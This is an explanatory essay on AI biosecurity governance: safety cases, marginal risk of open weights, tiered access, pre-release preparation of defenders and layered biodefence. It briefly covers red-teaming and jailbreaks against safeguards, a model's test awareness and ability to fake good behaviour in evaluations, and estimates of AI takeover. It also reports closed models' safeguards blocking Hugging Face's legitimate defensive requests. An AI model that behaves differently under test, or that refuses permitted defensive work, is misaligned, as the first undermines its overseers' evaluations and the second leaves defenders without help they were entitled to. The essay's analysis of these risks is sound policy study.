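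Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an argument about safeguards for an imaginary hosted model. Without safeguards, the model could help a novice with less than $30,000 make a dangerous pathogen. The main claim is that, with safeguards, the model adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. The developer divides this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence:

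| Claim | Evidence | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of the capability tests | Whether they missed another route |
| Safeguards make that route much slower | A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, records how long it takes | Whether real attackers are more skilled or ask for different things |
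| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Experts' judgement that it could not fake good behaviour reliably | Whether newer models can |
| The developer will repair failing safeguards in time | Continuous testing and a promise to act within a month | Whether an attack could succeed sooner |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Company procedures, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Whether someone could steal the weights |

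The developer then converts the red team's results into an estimate of harm:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *p(t)* is the chance of success after an attacker has spent time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The integral is the chance that an average attempt succeeds. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model and with no model, and the difference is the uplift.

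In this formula, safeguards work by delaying the attacker. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to get a certain amount of help from an unguarded model, and getting past the safeguards adds 100 days. An attacker who gives up after 60 days would get that help from the unguarded model but not from the guarded one.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a promise to act within one month was enough. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, but a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. The method works poorly for threats where a few answers could enable great harm, because the developer would have no time to react.

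The table also shows how a safety case can become outdated. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues could argue that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra has shown signs of test awareness, so a developer would now need stronger evidence for that claim. The case also covers only help for novices. A company worried about help for experts, as at OpenAI's Critical level or Anthropic's CB-2, would need a separate one. In 2024 *Safety case template for frontier AI* said that a case covering every risk from a frontier model was not yet feasible.

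*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist for finding weaknesses in safety cases about cyberattacks, and much of it applies to biology too. For example, reviewers should check whether "uplift" has the same meaning throughout the argument, and whether the developer has looked for evidence against its own claim. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *After Mythos* that having to state assumptions and remaining uncertainties imposes a discipline that system cards alone do not.

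### The cost of a three-month delay

In a hypothetical case with assumed numbers, a company can release a model now or spend three months improving its safeguards. The extra work would halve the chance that the release leads to an attack that kills one million people. But the delay would also slow medical research, and 500 people would die as a result.

The expected number of deaths that the company avoids by waiting is the chance of an attack × ½ × 1,000,000.

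| Chance that releasing now leads to an attack | Expected deaths avoided by waiting | Lives lost through the delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 500 | Release now |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 500 | Release now |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 500 | Equal |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 500 | Wait |

The break-even chance also depends on the other inputs. If the delay led to 5,000 deaths, the break-even chance would rise to 1 in 100. If the extra work removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even chance would be 1 in 200. Waiting does little good unless the company uses the time to make the model safer.

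The probability is the hardest input to estimate. Selgelid describes a dispute over laboratory accidents in research on dangerous pathogens. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in a laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier, allowing for the special precautions in his own laboratory, calculated that one would occur every 33 billion years. The probability of deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate because it depends on what attackers choose to do.

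If plausible estimates of a model's risk run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the arithmetic can support either releasing the model or withholding it. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer bears it, there must be enough evidence to bring the whole plausible range below the break-even point before release, whereas a burden on the critics lets the company go ahead until they show that the risk is above that point.

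People may also reasonably care about more than averages. In an invented example about bird flu research, Selgelid compares 10 million expected deaths without the research to 9.66 million with it, but the research brings a 0.06% chance of a pandemic that kills 2.5 billion people. A decision-maker who minimises expected deaths would do the research, while one who wants to avoid the worst outcome would not. Selgelid objects that the first rule may accept too much risk of disaster, and that the second ignores how likely the disaster is and what benefits people give up to avoid it.

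### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, and some feared that this recombinant DNA could make harmless bacteria dangerous. The president of the US National Academy of Sciences asked the biochemist Paul Berg for advice, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. On 26 July 1974, Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter calling for a voluntary pause. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the pause covered two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria types of resistance they did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can copy themselves inside bacteria. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause.

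In February 1975, 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California. They concluded, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should go ahead under strict guidelines, which the NIH issued in July 1976. Riskier experiments required stronger physical containment, up to airlocks and protective clothing, and in some cases bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed controls, but none became law. However, the NIH funded most of the work and could withhold money from scientists who broke the rules.

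The scientists at Asilomar did not prove that the research was safe. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that they had little data for a scientifically defensible judgement. They used the pause to agree on safeguards, which they matched to the estimated risk, much as AI companies now say they do. Berg reports that hundreds of millions of experiments followed without any documented hazard to public health. The fear was therefore largely mistaken, but the pause slowed progress only briefly. Critics complained that the conference ignored biological warfare, but Berg replies that such dangers were still far off and that the immediate question was whether the experiments themselves were safe.

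The pause on H5N1 bird flu research is closer to the problem with AI, because people also feared deliberate misuse. Teams led by Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had created strains that spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. A US advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the detailed methods, but later approved full publication of revised papers. Selgelid writes that influenza researchers imposed a voluntary moratorium on such experiments from January 2012 to February 2013. The US government adopted a policy on funding them in 2013. In 2014, after safety lapses in government laboratories, it paused funding for a wider group of experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS while it assessed the risks and benefits.

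The voluntary moratorium did not settle the dispute. The scientist David Relman objected that researchers were putting the public at risk after consulting only scientists, some of whom had conflicts of interest. Berg thinks Asilomar succeeded partly because the scientists warned of the risks themselves, against their own interests and before opposition hardened. He doubts the same process would work for disputes that involve economic self-interest, and AI companies have a lot of money at stake.

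### Proving a negative

Critics object that nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker. A literal demand for proof would therefore stop every release. A commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof*, a post in favour of the view, suggests "burden of evidence" as a better phrase. In practice, a developer might report that it had put a certain amount of effort into attacking its safeguards and found no problems.

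This answers the objection, but it makes the standard less clear, because a developer that doesn't look very hard will also find no problems. If the developer can decide afterwards how much testing was enough, the demand for proof becomes as vague as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. A safety case avoids this only if the developer sets in advance the acceptable level of risk and the amount of testing.

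The company may also misjudge its own evidence. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* argues that the precautionary principle gives scientists little guidance, and that their biases and limited knowledge lead to mistakes when they weigh risks against benefits. It proposes that scientists share responsibility with others who can assess these more completely and with less bias. AI developers have the same problem, and commercial interest adds to the pressure on their judgment.

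### Lives lost by waiting

Delaying a release can also lead to deaths. Sunstein argues that the strongest version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself, because any course of action may create serious danger. His example is genetically modified crops, which might cause harm but might also prevent a famine. Similarly, a model might help a terrorist or speed up the development of a vaccine.

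One reply is that it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* discusses Weckert and Moor's argument that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. Most people think it is worse to drown a child than to fail to save one who is drowning. If the company in the example gave double weight to deaths from an attack, the break-even chance would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. However, some people deny that harming is morally different from failing to help. The developer would also enable the killing rather than carry it out, so the extra weight should probably be smaller than it would be for the attacker.

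A better reply is that the company can often reduce the harm from waiting. Much of the medical benefit comes from scientists, and a company can give vetted scientists access while it holds back the public release, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-6. A staged release also lets the company learn how people use the model before it reaches many more. Selgelid treats the ethical acceptability of risky research as a matter of degree that rises as the risks become more manageable. By the same reasoning, developers should need the strongest evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights, weaker evidence before opening a hosted model to the public, and weaker still before giving it to a few vetted laboratories.

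## The view that only added risk should count against release

Suppose a developer cannot prove that its model is safe, but an attacker could get the same help from another model that anyone can already download. Withholding the new model would deprive scientists of it and protect nobody. People who hold this view think that only the danger a release adds should count against it. They call this marginal risk:

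marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Uplift is how much a model helps an attacker. Marginal risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well society can stop them. A model might give an attacker a lot of uplift over a textbook and still add almost no marginal risk if a rival model offers the same help.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method for judging open-weight models. The 25 authors include academics such as Arvind Narayanan and employees of Meta and Hugging Face. They ask anyone assessing a danger from open models to:

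- describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
- establish how large the risk is without open models;
- describe the defences that already exist;
- give evidence that open models add to the risk;
- consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that only one had fully analysed the added risk. Judging models by added risk doesn't always favour openness. The paper concluded that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but a considerable amount in the creation of fake sexual images of real people.

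The US government used the same idea in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered whether to restrict open weights. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- it is greater with open weights than with closed ones;
- it is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines;
- it goes beyond the risk from weights that developers have already released.

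NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them. That advice is more than two years old, and models have since become much more capable.

### The case for wide access

Language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that attackers can already find it on the internet. They cite two studies from early 2024 in which a language model did not give people significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet alone did. Those results are weak evidence about today's models.

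Information may not be the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin but used it badly. Some people answer Anthropic's warnings about open models by pointing out that the practical barriers to making biological or nuclear weapons are far higher than those to attacking software, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article from @IT on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

If the hardest steps come after the attacker has the information, the best defences may be those that block these later steps. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whichever model advised the customer. Restricting one model, by contrast, affects only that model's users.

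Restricting open models also has drawbacks. Researchers who study how models work internally need the weights. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need the same model to remain available, but companies regularly retire hosted models. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer. Open weights also spread power, because users can change an open model's behaviour, while the developer of a closed model decides alone what it will answer. Attackers can use the same freedom to remove an open model's safeguards.

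Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge limits to these benefits. Some research requires the training data as well as the weights, and developers of open models often keep that data private. Open weights also do little to reduce the power of the few companies that make advanced chips. The economic benefit is uncertain. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of it and inferred a possible benefit from figures on open science and open-source software.

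Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face came under attack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. @IT reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Closed developers could provide much of this benefit by giving vetted defenders fuller access.

Companies that publish or use open models have made this argument to the US government. In comments to NTIA, Meta asked the agency to compare open models with both closed models and older technologies. The software company GitHub wrote that "available evidence of the marginal risks of open release does not substantiate government restrictions." Databricks, another software company, wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level".

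The dispute returned in July 2026, after the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter against restricting open models. Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral signed it, Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, publishes its own to sell more hardware. The letter is therefore poor evidence about biological risk, though it does show how much support open models have in the industry.

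### One release against three baselines

The marginal risk depends on what the world would contain without the release. In an example with invented numbers, a company is about to publish the weights of a new model. With the model available, the yearly risk of a biological attack that kills one million people is 20 in 10,000.

| What attackers have without the release | Yearly chance without the release | Marginal risk | Expected deaths added per year |
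|---|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 10 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| The internet and existing hosted models | 12 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 | 800 |
| The internet, existing hosted models and existing open models | 18 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 200 |

The company could truthfully say that the same release adds 1,000 expected deaths a year or 200, depending on what it compares the release with. A comparison with the internet alone shows how much danger all AI models together have added. A comparison with hosted models shows how much of that danger comes from open weights, but the figure depends on the hosted models' safeguards. If attackers could easily get past them, the chance without open models might be 17 in 10,000 instead of 12, and open weights would add only 3 in 10,000. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. A comparison with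 existing open models shows what the company's own decision would change, because nobody can recall the weights that others have published.

OpenAI faced a similar decision about gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting related to biological risk. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, two leading open-weight models of the time, scored about the same. On this test, gpt-oss-120b added little to what people could already download. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the release could add new capabilities relevant to biological risk.

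Zhang adds that such comparisons require a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. He proposes that before testing a model, developers describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model might greatly help an amateur working alone but add almost nothing for a team with a laboratory, so a single figure for marginal risk can obscure the group that matters most.

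### How small steps add up

The main objection is that each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose, in the example above, that every developer refuses to publish a model that adds more than 3 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. If ten models in a row each add 2 in 10,000, all of them pass, yet the yearly chance more than doubles, from 18 to 38 in 10,000.

NTIA's definition has this problem because its last condition excludes the risk from weights already released. The agency warned that it is unwise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. But a regulator that counted only marginal risk in NTIA's sense would have no grounds to stop such a release.

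One reply is to compare every model with the tools available in a fixed year. Suppose the developers in the example choose a year before any capable models existed, so that the baseline stays at 10 in 10,000, and limit the total added risk to 15 in 10,000. The existing models already add 8. Three more releases would bring the total to 14, and a fourth would exceed the limit.

Of the four thresholds compared earlier, only OpenAI's High has a fixed baseline year, 2021, although Anthropic suggests a fixed year for a different threshold. A company whose threshold has a fixed year may still use a moving baseline when it decides on a release, if its rules let it consider the risk that competitors already pose.

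Measuring a model's risk against the tools of a fixed year, such as 2021, also has a weakness. The risk can look large even when several equally dangerous models are already free to download and withholding another would prevent little harm. A moving baseline, which compares a model with what is available now, is therefore the right way to estimate what one decision will change, but a bad basis for a rule that every developer follows. It also suggests that scrutiny matters most for the release that first makes a dangerous ability freely available, because that release adds far more risk than later ones that repeat it.

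Judging releases by marginal risk also requires deciding who must provide the evidence. NTIA noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may appear only after release, which is too late for a model with open weights. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that existing research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons. A lack of evidence for added risk does not show that the risk is small, particularly when few people have tested for it.

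They also say their method cannot settle a release decision alone. It provides no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### How long withholding a model delays access

If other developers will soon publish an equally capable model, a company that withholds its weights only delays an attacker's access. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a summary of the NTIA report, lists measuring this delay among the recommended tasks for government.

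Researchers now measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in several ways. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability and compares the best open and closed models on it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a similar index for cybersecurity. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports an estimate by Mozilla, a non-profit that advocates open models, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first public closed model that matched an open model's score and counts the time between that model's release and the release of the open model's weights.

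| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, reporting Mozilla | Length of tasks, data to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, at its release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model, at its release in December 2026 | 175 days |

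The gap is not closing steadily. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that it had widened slightly since October 2025.

On these figures, a company that offers its best model only as a hosted service delays free access to similar ability by roughly two to seven months. But none of the estimates measures biological ability, and the longer lag in cybersecurity shows that the delay varies by field. The estimates also start from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer spends several months on safety work before any release, attackers wait those months too.

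Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware, and Mozilla says most people who have the model cannot run it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the index Mozilla used. An amateur attacker may therefore get less help from an open model than the leading scores suggest. But an attacker could rent computers or use a company that hosts the model, although that company might notice the misuse.

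The effect of withholding a model also depends on whether other companies withhold theirs. In May 2025, six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger protections, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1. Özcan and colleagues use the two models to show that one company can publish what another considers too dangerous to release openly. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Claude Opus 4 scores 143 and the updated R1 scores 142, a difference well within the margin of error. These scores don't show that R1 was equally good at biology, but Anthropic's caution may have delayed attackers very little.

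A national restriction would have the same limit. In early December 2026 the most capable open model was Chinese, so a rule that bound only American developers would not have kept it from anyone. The leading American open model was about three months further behind the best closed models.

### Tiered openness

A middle position is to base each model's openness on how dangerous it is. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers let anyone download most models but restrict frontier models that exceed a safety threshold. If a restricted model has clear scientific value, the developer could let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments on the model without having the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be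 too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

Releasing a model only to verified researchers would preserve much of the scientific benefit without making the model available to every attacker. Researchers could examine or modify it in ways that an ordinary hosted service doesn't allow. But this approach would do less to spread power, because someone would have to decide who counts as verified.

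Vetted downloads are vulnerable to leaks. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, as evidence that restrictions on who may hold the weights are hard to enforce. If one approved researcher leaks a copy, the release becomes permanently open. A sandbox therefore seems much better than a vetted download for a model that might help people make biological weapons, even though a sandbox costs more to run and limits what researchers can do.

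Tiers also work only if developers agree on them. If one company keeps a model in a sandbox while a competitor publishes an equivalent, the sandbox inconveniences the first company's researchers, and attackers use the competitor's model. Özcan and colleagues therefore want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds and tests.

### When withholding weights begins to matter

Some people expect open models to cause many deaths but still would not campaign against their release. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the effect of open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that they would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only hosted models with good safeguards had this ability.

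The estimate relies on a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts the deaths from COVID-19 at 30 million and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would cause an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so to reach his figure, either the increase must be about 0.3 points or the pandemics must be worse than COVID-19. He says the estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people would attempt an attack.

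His figure is the risk that all such models together add compared with guarded hosted models. Each developer after the first could therefore say that its release adds only a small part of the 100,000 expected deaths. On the same figures, delaying the first such release by even four months would avoid about 33,000 expected deaths.

Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights would justify this harm. He still thinks the releases probably do more good than harm, because they help researchers outside AI companies study how to keep AI under control and raise public awareness of what AI can do. He puts the chance that AI systems will take control from humans at about 30%, and expects AI to kill, on average, perhaps 20% of people through takeover and other causes, or about 1.6 billion of the world's 8 billion people. Open models would offset a year of the harm he estimates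 if they reduced that toll by one part in 16,000.

Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the conclusion depends on Greenblatt's judgement that open weights reduce the larger danger at all. He acknowledges that they could also increase it by speeding up AI development. Someone who thinks AI takeover is unlikely, or that closed developers could give safety researchers enough access, would reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of deaths. The people who would die have also not agreed to this trade-off. Greenblatt calls such a release "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate third party makes the decision. He would not campaign for or against such releases.

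He thinks withholding weights becomes more important as models become more capable. Open release would probably do more harm than good once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less certain about models that significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but expects the danger to be much greater at that point.

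At the lower level, Greenblatt also wants developers of open models to test them properly and remove dangerous virology from the training data. He guesses that removing it might cut the risk to a half or a third, although an attacker could train the model on that material later. He thinks better screening of DNA orders, including checks on who the customers are, could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but he noted that such defences were not yet in place in 2025. A developer that cites outside defences to justify an open release therefore needs to check that they exist.

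## The view that developers must help society prepare before release

People who hold this view think that developers owe the public more than safeguards on their own models, because someone could get past those safeguards or learn enough from a rival's model to make a weapon. The outcome would then depend on how ready other institutions are, including the companies that screen DNA orders and the hospitals and public health agencies that would have to contain an outbreak. Developers cannot do this work themselves, but on this view they should warn these institutions and help them prepare before releasing a model that raises the danger.

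Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has expressed a similar view. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a 'world first'* quotes him as saying that no company can sufficiently reduce the dangers on its own, and that "we will need a society-wide response" to threats such as new biological agents. But governments could organise and pay for that response while companies release models on their own schedule. The case for giving developers a share of the work is that they learn what a model can do before anyone else does, and that their models both create the need for new defences and earn them money.

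A modest version of the duty requires the company to start helping before release, while a strict version requires it to wait until the defences work. The strict version could delay a release by years, because some defences take that long to build.

### Acting while change is still cheap

The view has its roots in the study of how societies govern new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

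An AI developer faces the same problem with each model. Before training ends, it can still remove dangerous virology from the training data or plan a narrow release, but it can only estimate what the model will be able to do. Once it has published the weights, anyone can find out what the model does, but it is too late to recall it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. For AI models, that favours hosted access over open weights, and a small first release over a large one.

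David Guston, in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), described three main elements that a society needs to manage a technology while it still can: foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means working through several plausible futures instead of relying on one prediction. A developer might plan both for a model that helps novices with known agents and for one that helps experts with new ones, without deciding which is more likely. Engagement means talking to the public and others affected before opinions harden. Integration means bringing people who study risk and society into the laboratory, where their questions can affect the work. For a model release, a biosecurity specialist would join while staff were still choosing the training data. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release, after the developer had made most of those choices.

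*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, proposes a related approach. Two of its four parts, anticipation and inclusion, largely match Guston's foresight and engagement. The third, reflexivity, means that an organisation examines its own assumptions and interests. An AI company might ask, for example, whether it favours defences that use a lot of AI. The fourth, responsiveness, means changing course because of what the organisation has learned. A developer that consults widely after fixing its launch date is not being responsive. OpenAI changed course when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it cited its own safety standards rather than anyone else's readiness.

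### What a developer can do, from training to after release

The first opportunity comes before training ends, when a developer can forecast what its next model will do. OpenAI did this in 2025, when its executives said they expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level in biology. Outsiders can extrapolate too. SecureBio combines several biology tests into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index, and tells policymakers to expect it to keep rising, though a hospital cannot use a test score to plan.

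Threat scenarios are more useful to a hospital because they describe who might attack, how the attack would unfold and who would have to respond. *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, a RAND paper, describes a workshop that RAND held in Paris in 2025 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. About 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions discussed the challenges and possible solutions. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later workshop that concentrated on resilience. Research organisations convened both workshops, and neither was about a particular company's coming release. OpenAI draws up threat models with outside experts, but mainly to choose its own safeguards.

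A developer that expects a model to have a dangerous ability should warn governments. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that nuclear and biological risks "may soon emerge", according to TechRadar. A health ministry can do little with such a general warning. It would need to know what kind of ability to expect, roughly when, and which of its defences the ability would weaken. It would also need someone whose job was to receive the warning and act on it.

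A company can give defenders access to a model before releasing it widely. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, which began in late May 2026, sponsors vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and extends access to government partners, according to Hindustan Times. Defenders' access does not always come before the public's. With GPT-Rosalind-6, approved biologists got more complete answers than other users but no head start, because OpenAI had already released the underlying model.

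Developers can also help build shared defences. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs run a "bioresilience" programme to help governments and scientists prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that DeepMind has built more than 15 partnerships for this purpose. DeepMind has also developed SynthID Bio, an experimental watermark in a protein's structure that might one day help investigators trace where a design came from.

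After release, a company can report misuse. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had repeatedly shut down misuse attempts, including research that could have supported bioweapons work. Closing an account stops one user for a while, but reporting what that user tried could help other developers and DNA suppliers recognise similar attempts.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The clearest example of giving defenders a head start comes from cybersecurity. In spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, financial networks and hospitals. Anthropic first gave access to selected companies and government agencies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not offer the model to the public. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that this gave defenders time to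 probe the model, identify exposed systems and strengthen them against the attacks it could enable. Two months later Anthropic released a model called Fable to the public, with safeguards.

SecureBio calls the early access an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company's choice. Another developer with an equally capable model could have put it on sale immediately. The government had no settled process either, so when officials feared that people could get around Fable's safeguards, they raised the matter in informal talks and improvised a response. SecureBio doesn't estimate how many attacks the head start prevented, which would be hard to count.

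Some of this also applies to biology, where a model can help defenders and its developer knows about a new ability before they do. But in cybersecurity the same skill serves attack and defence almost directly, since finding a flaw shows the defender what to repair. The software's owner can then write a repair and send it to every affected computer. After a model identifies a dangerous pathogen, scientists still have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and clinics have to give it to people.

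It is also harder to tell when defenders need a head start in biology than in cybersecurity. Jasper Götting, who leads AI research at SecureBio, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in cyber capability is easy to detect, but detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra of RAND adds that nobody can test biology "end to end", because that would mean having someone build a weapon. Mythos Preview could demonstrate its ability on real software, but a biology model's warning signs are likely to be gradual and disputed. A company that waits for an equally clear demonstration may therefore never warn defenders.

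But the physical steps also give defenders more places to intervene. SecureBio notes that an attacker in biology must acquire materials and work within the limits of a laboratory, while a cyber attack can happen entirely on computers. The closest biological equivalent of Glasswing would probably be early access for companies that make DNA-screening software. They could test their products against a new model under controlled conditions and update them before the model's public release, as software owners did with Mythos Preview.

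### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an organisation dedicated to this kind of preparation. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit that will use frontier AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will work with the UK's public health, animal health and defence laboratories, and with the medicines regulator on emergencies and AI-designed drugs.

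| Contributor | What it will provide |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly trusted access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a British company | Access to its AI models for biology, and expertise |

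This is the clearest example so far of AI companies contributing to a public defence against biological threats. But the companies are contributing their own products and services, not cash. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and they cannot buy air filters or pay nurses. The lab may also come to depend on the firms whose models add to the danger. It could reduce that dependence by using models from several suppliers and raising other money, and the government intends to seek philanthropic funding.

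The companies are close to the state in other ways. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*, Reid (2026) quotes Matt Clifford praising the lab. Clifford leads international affairs at Anthropic and was previously the prime minister's AI adviser. This is a reason to want advice from people without ties to the contributors, though it doesn't make the lab a bad idea.

The announcement does not tie the lab's work to any model release, so OpenAI and Anthropic can launch a stronger model even if the lab has not produced a better test or a faster way to develop a vaccine. The lab therefore fits the modest version of the duty but not the strict one.

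### RAND's four layers

An AI lab's biosecurity measures are only part of what an attacker would have to get past. In August 2026, RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, by a team led by Guerra. It groups nine measures into four layers, which RAND describes as ways to create friction along an attacker's entire path.

| Layer | How it works | What an AI developer could contribute |
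|---|---|---|
| Information | Model safeguards and managed access keep dangerous knowledge from attackers | Its own safeguards and vetting of users |
| Materials | Screening keeps attackers from obtaining the DNA or RNA they need | Early access for makers of screening software |
| Detection | Real-time monitoring finds misuse early | Monitoring of accounts and reports to others |
| Response and attribution | A fast response limits the harm, and investigators identify who was responsible | Models and money for countermeasures and forensic research |

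Layers outside the model can matter as much as the AI developer's own safeguards. Suppose that the first three layers each stop half of all attempts and work independently. Then 12.5 in 100 attempts get through (½ × ½ × ½). If either the developer or DNA suppliers improve their layer so that it stops three-quarters of attempts, the figure falls to 6.25. A developer that has already made the easy improvements to its own safeguards may therefore protect more people by paying for better DNA screening than by refining its model further.

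In practice, the layers of defence are not independent, because an attacker who is good at defeating one is probably good at defeating others. Guerra says model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Early detection and attribution might deter such a state. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, calls a similar idea "deterrence by resilience". If an adversary expects a target to contain an outbreak quickly, it has less to gain from starting one. Deterrence would work less well on someone who doesn't care about strategic advantage, but a strong public health system would still limit how many people that person could hurt.

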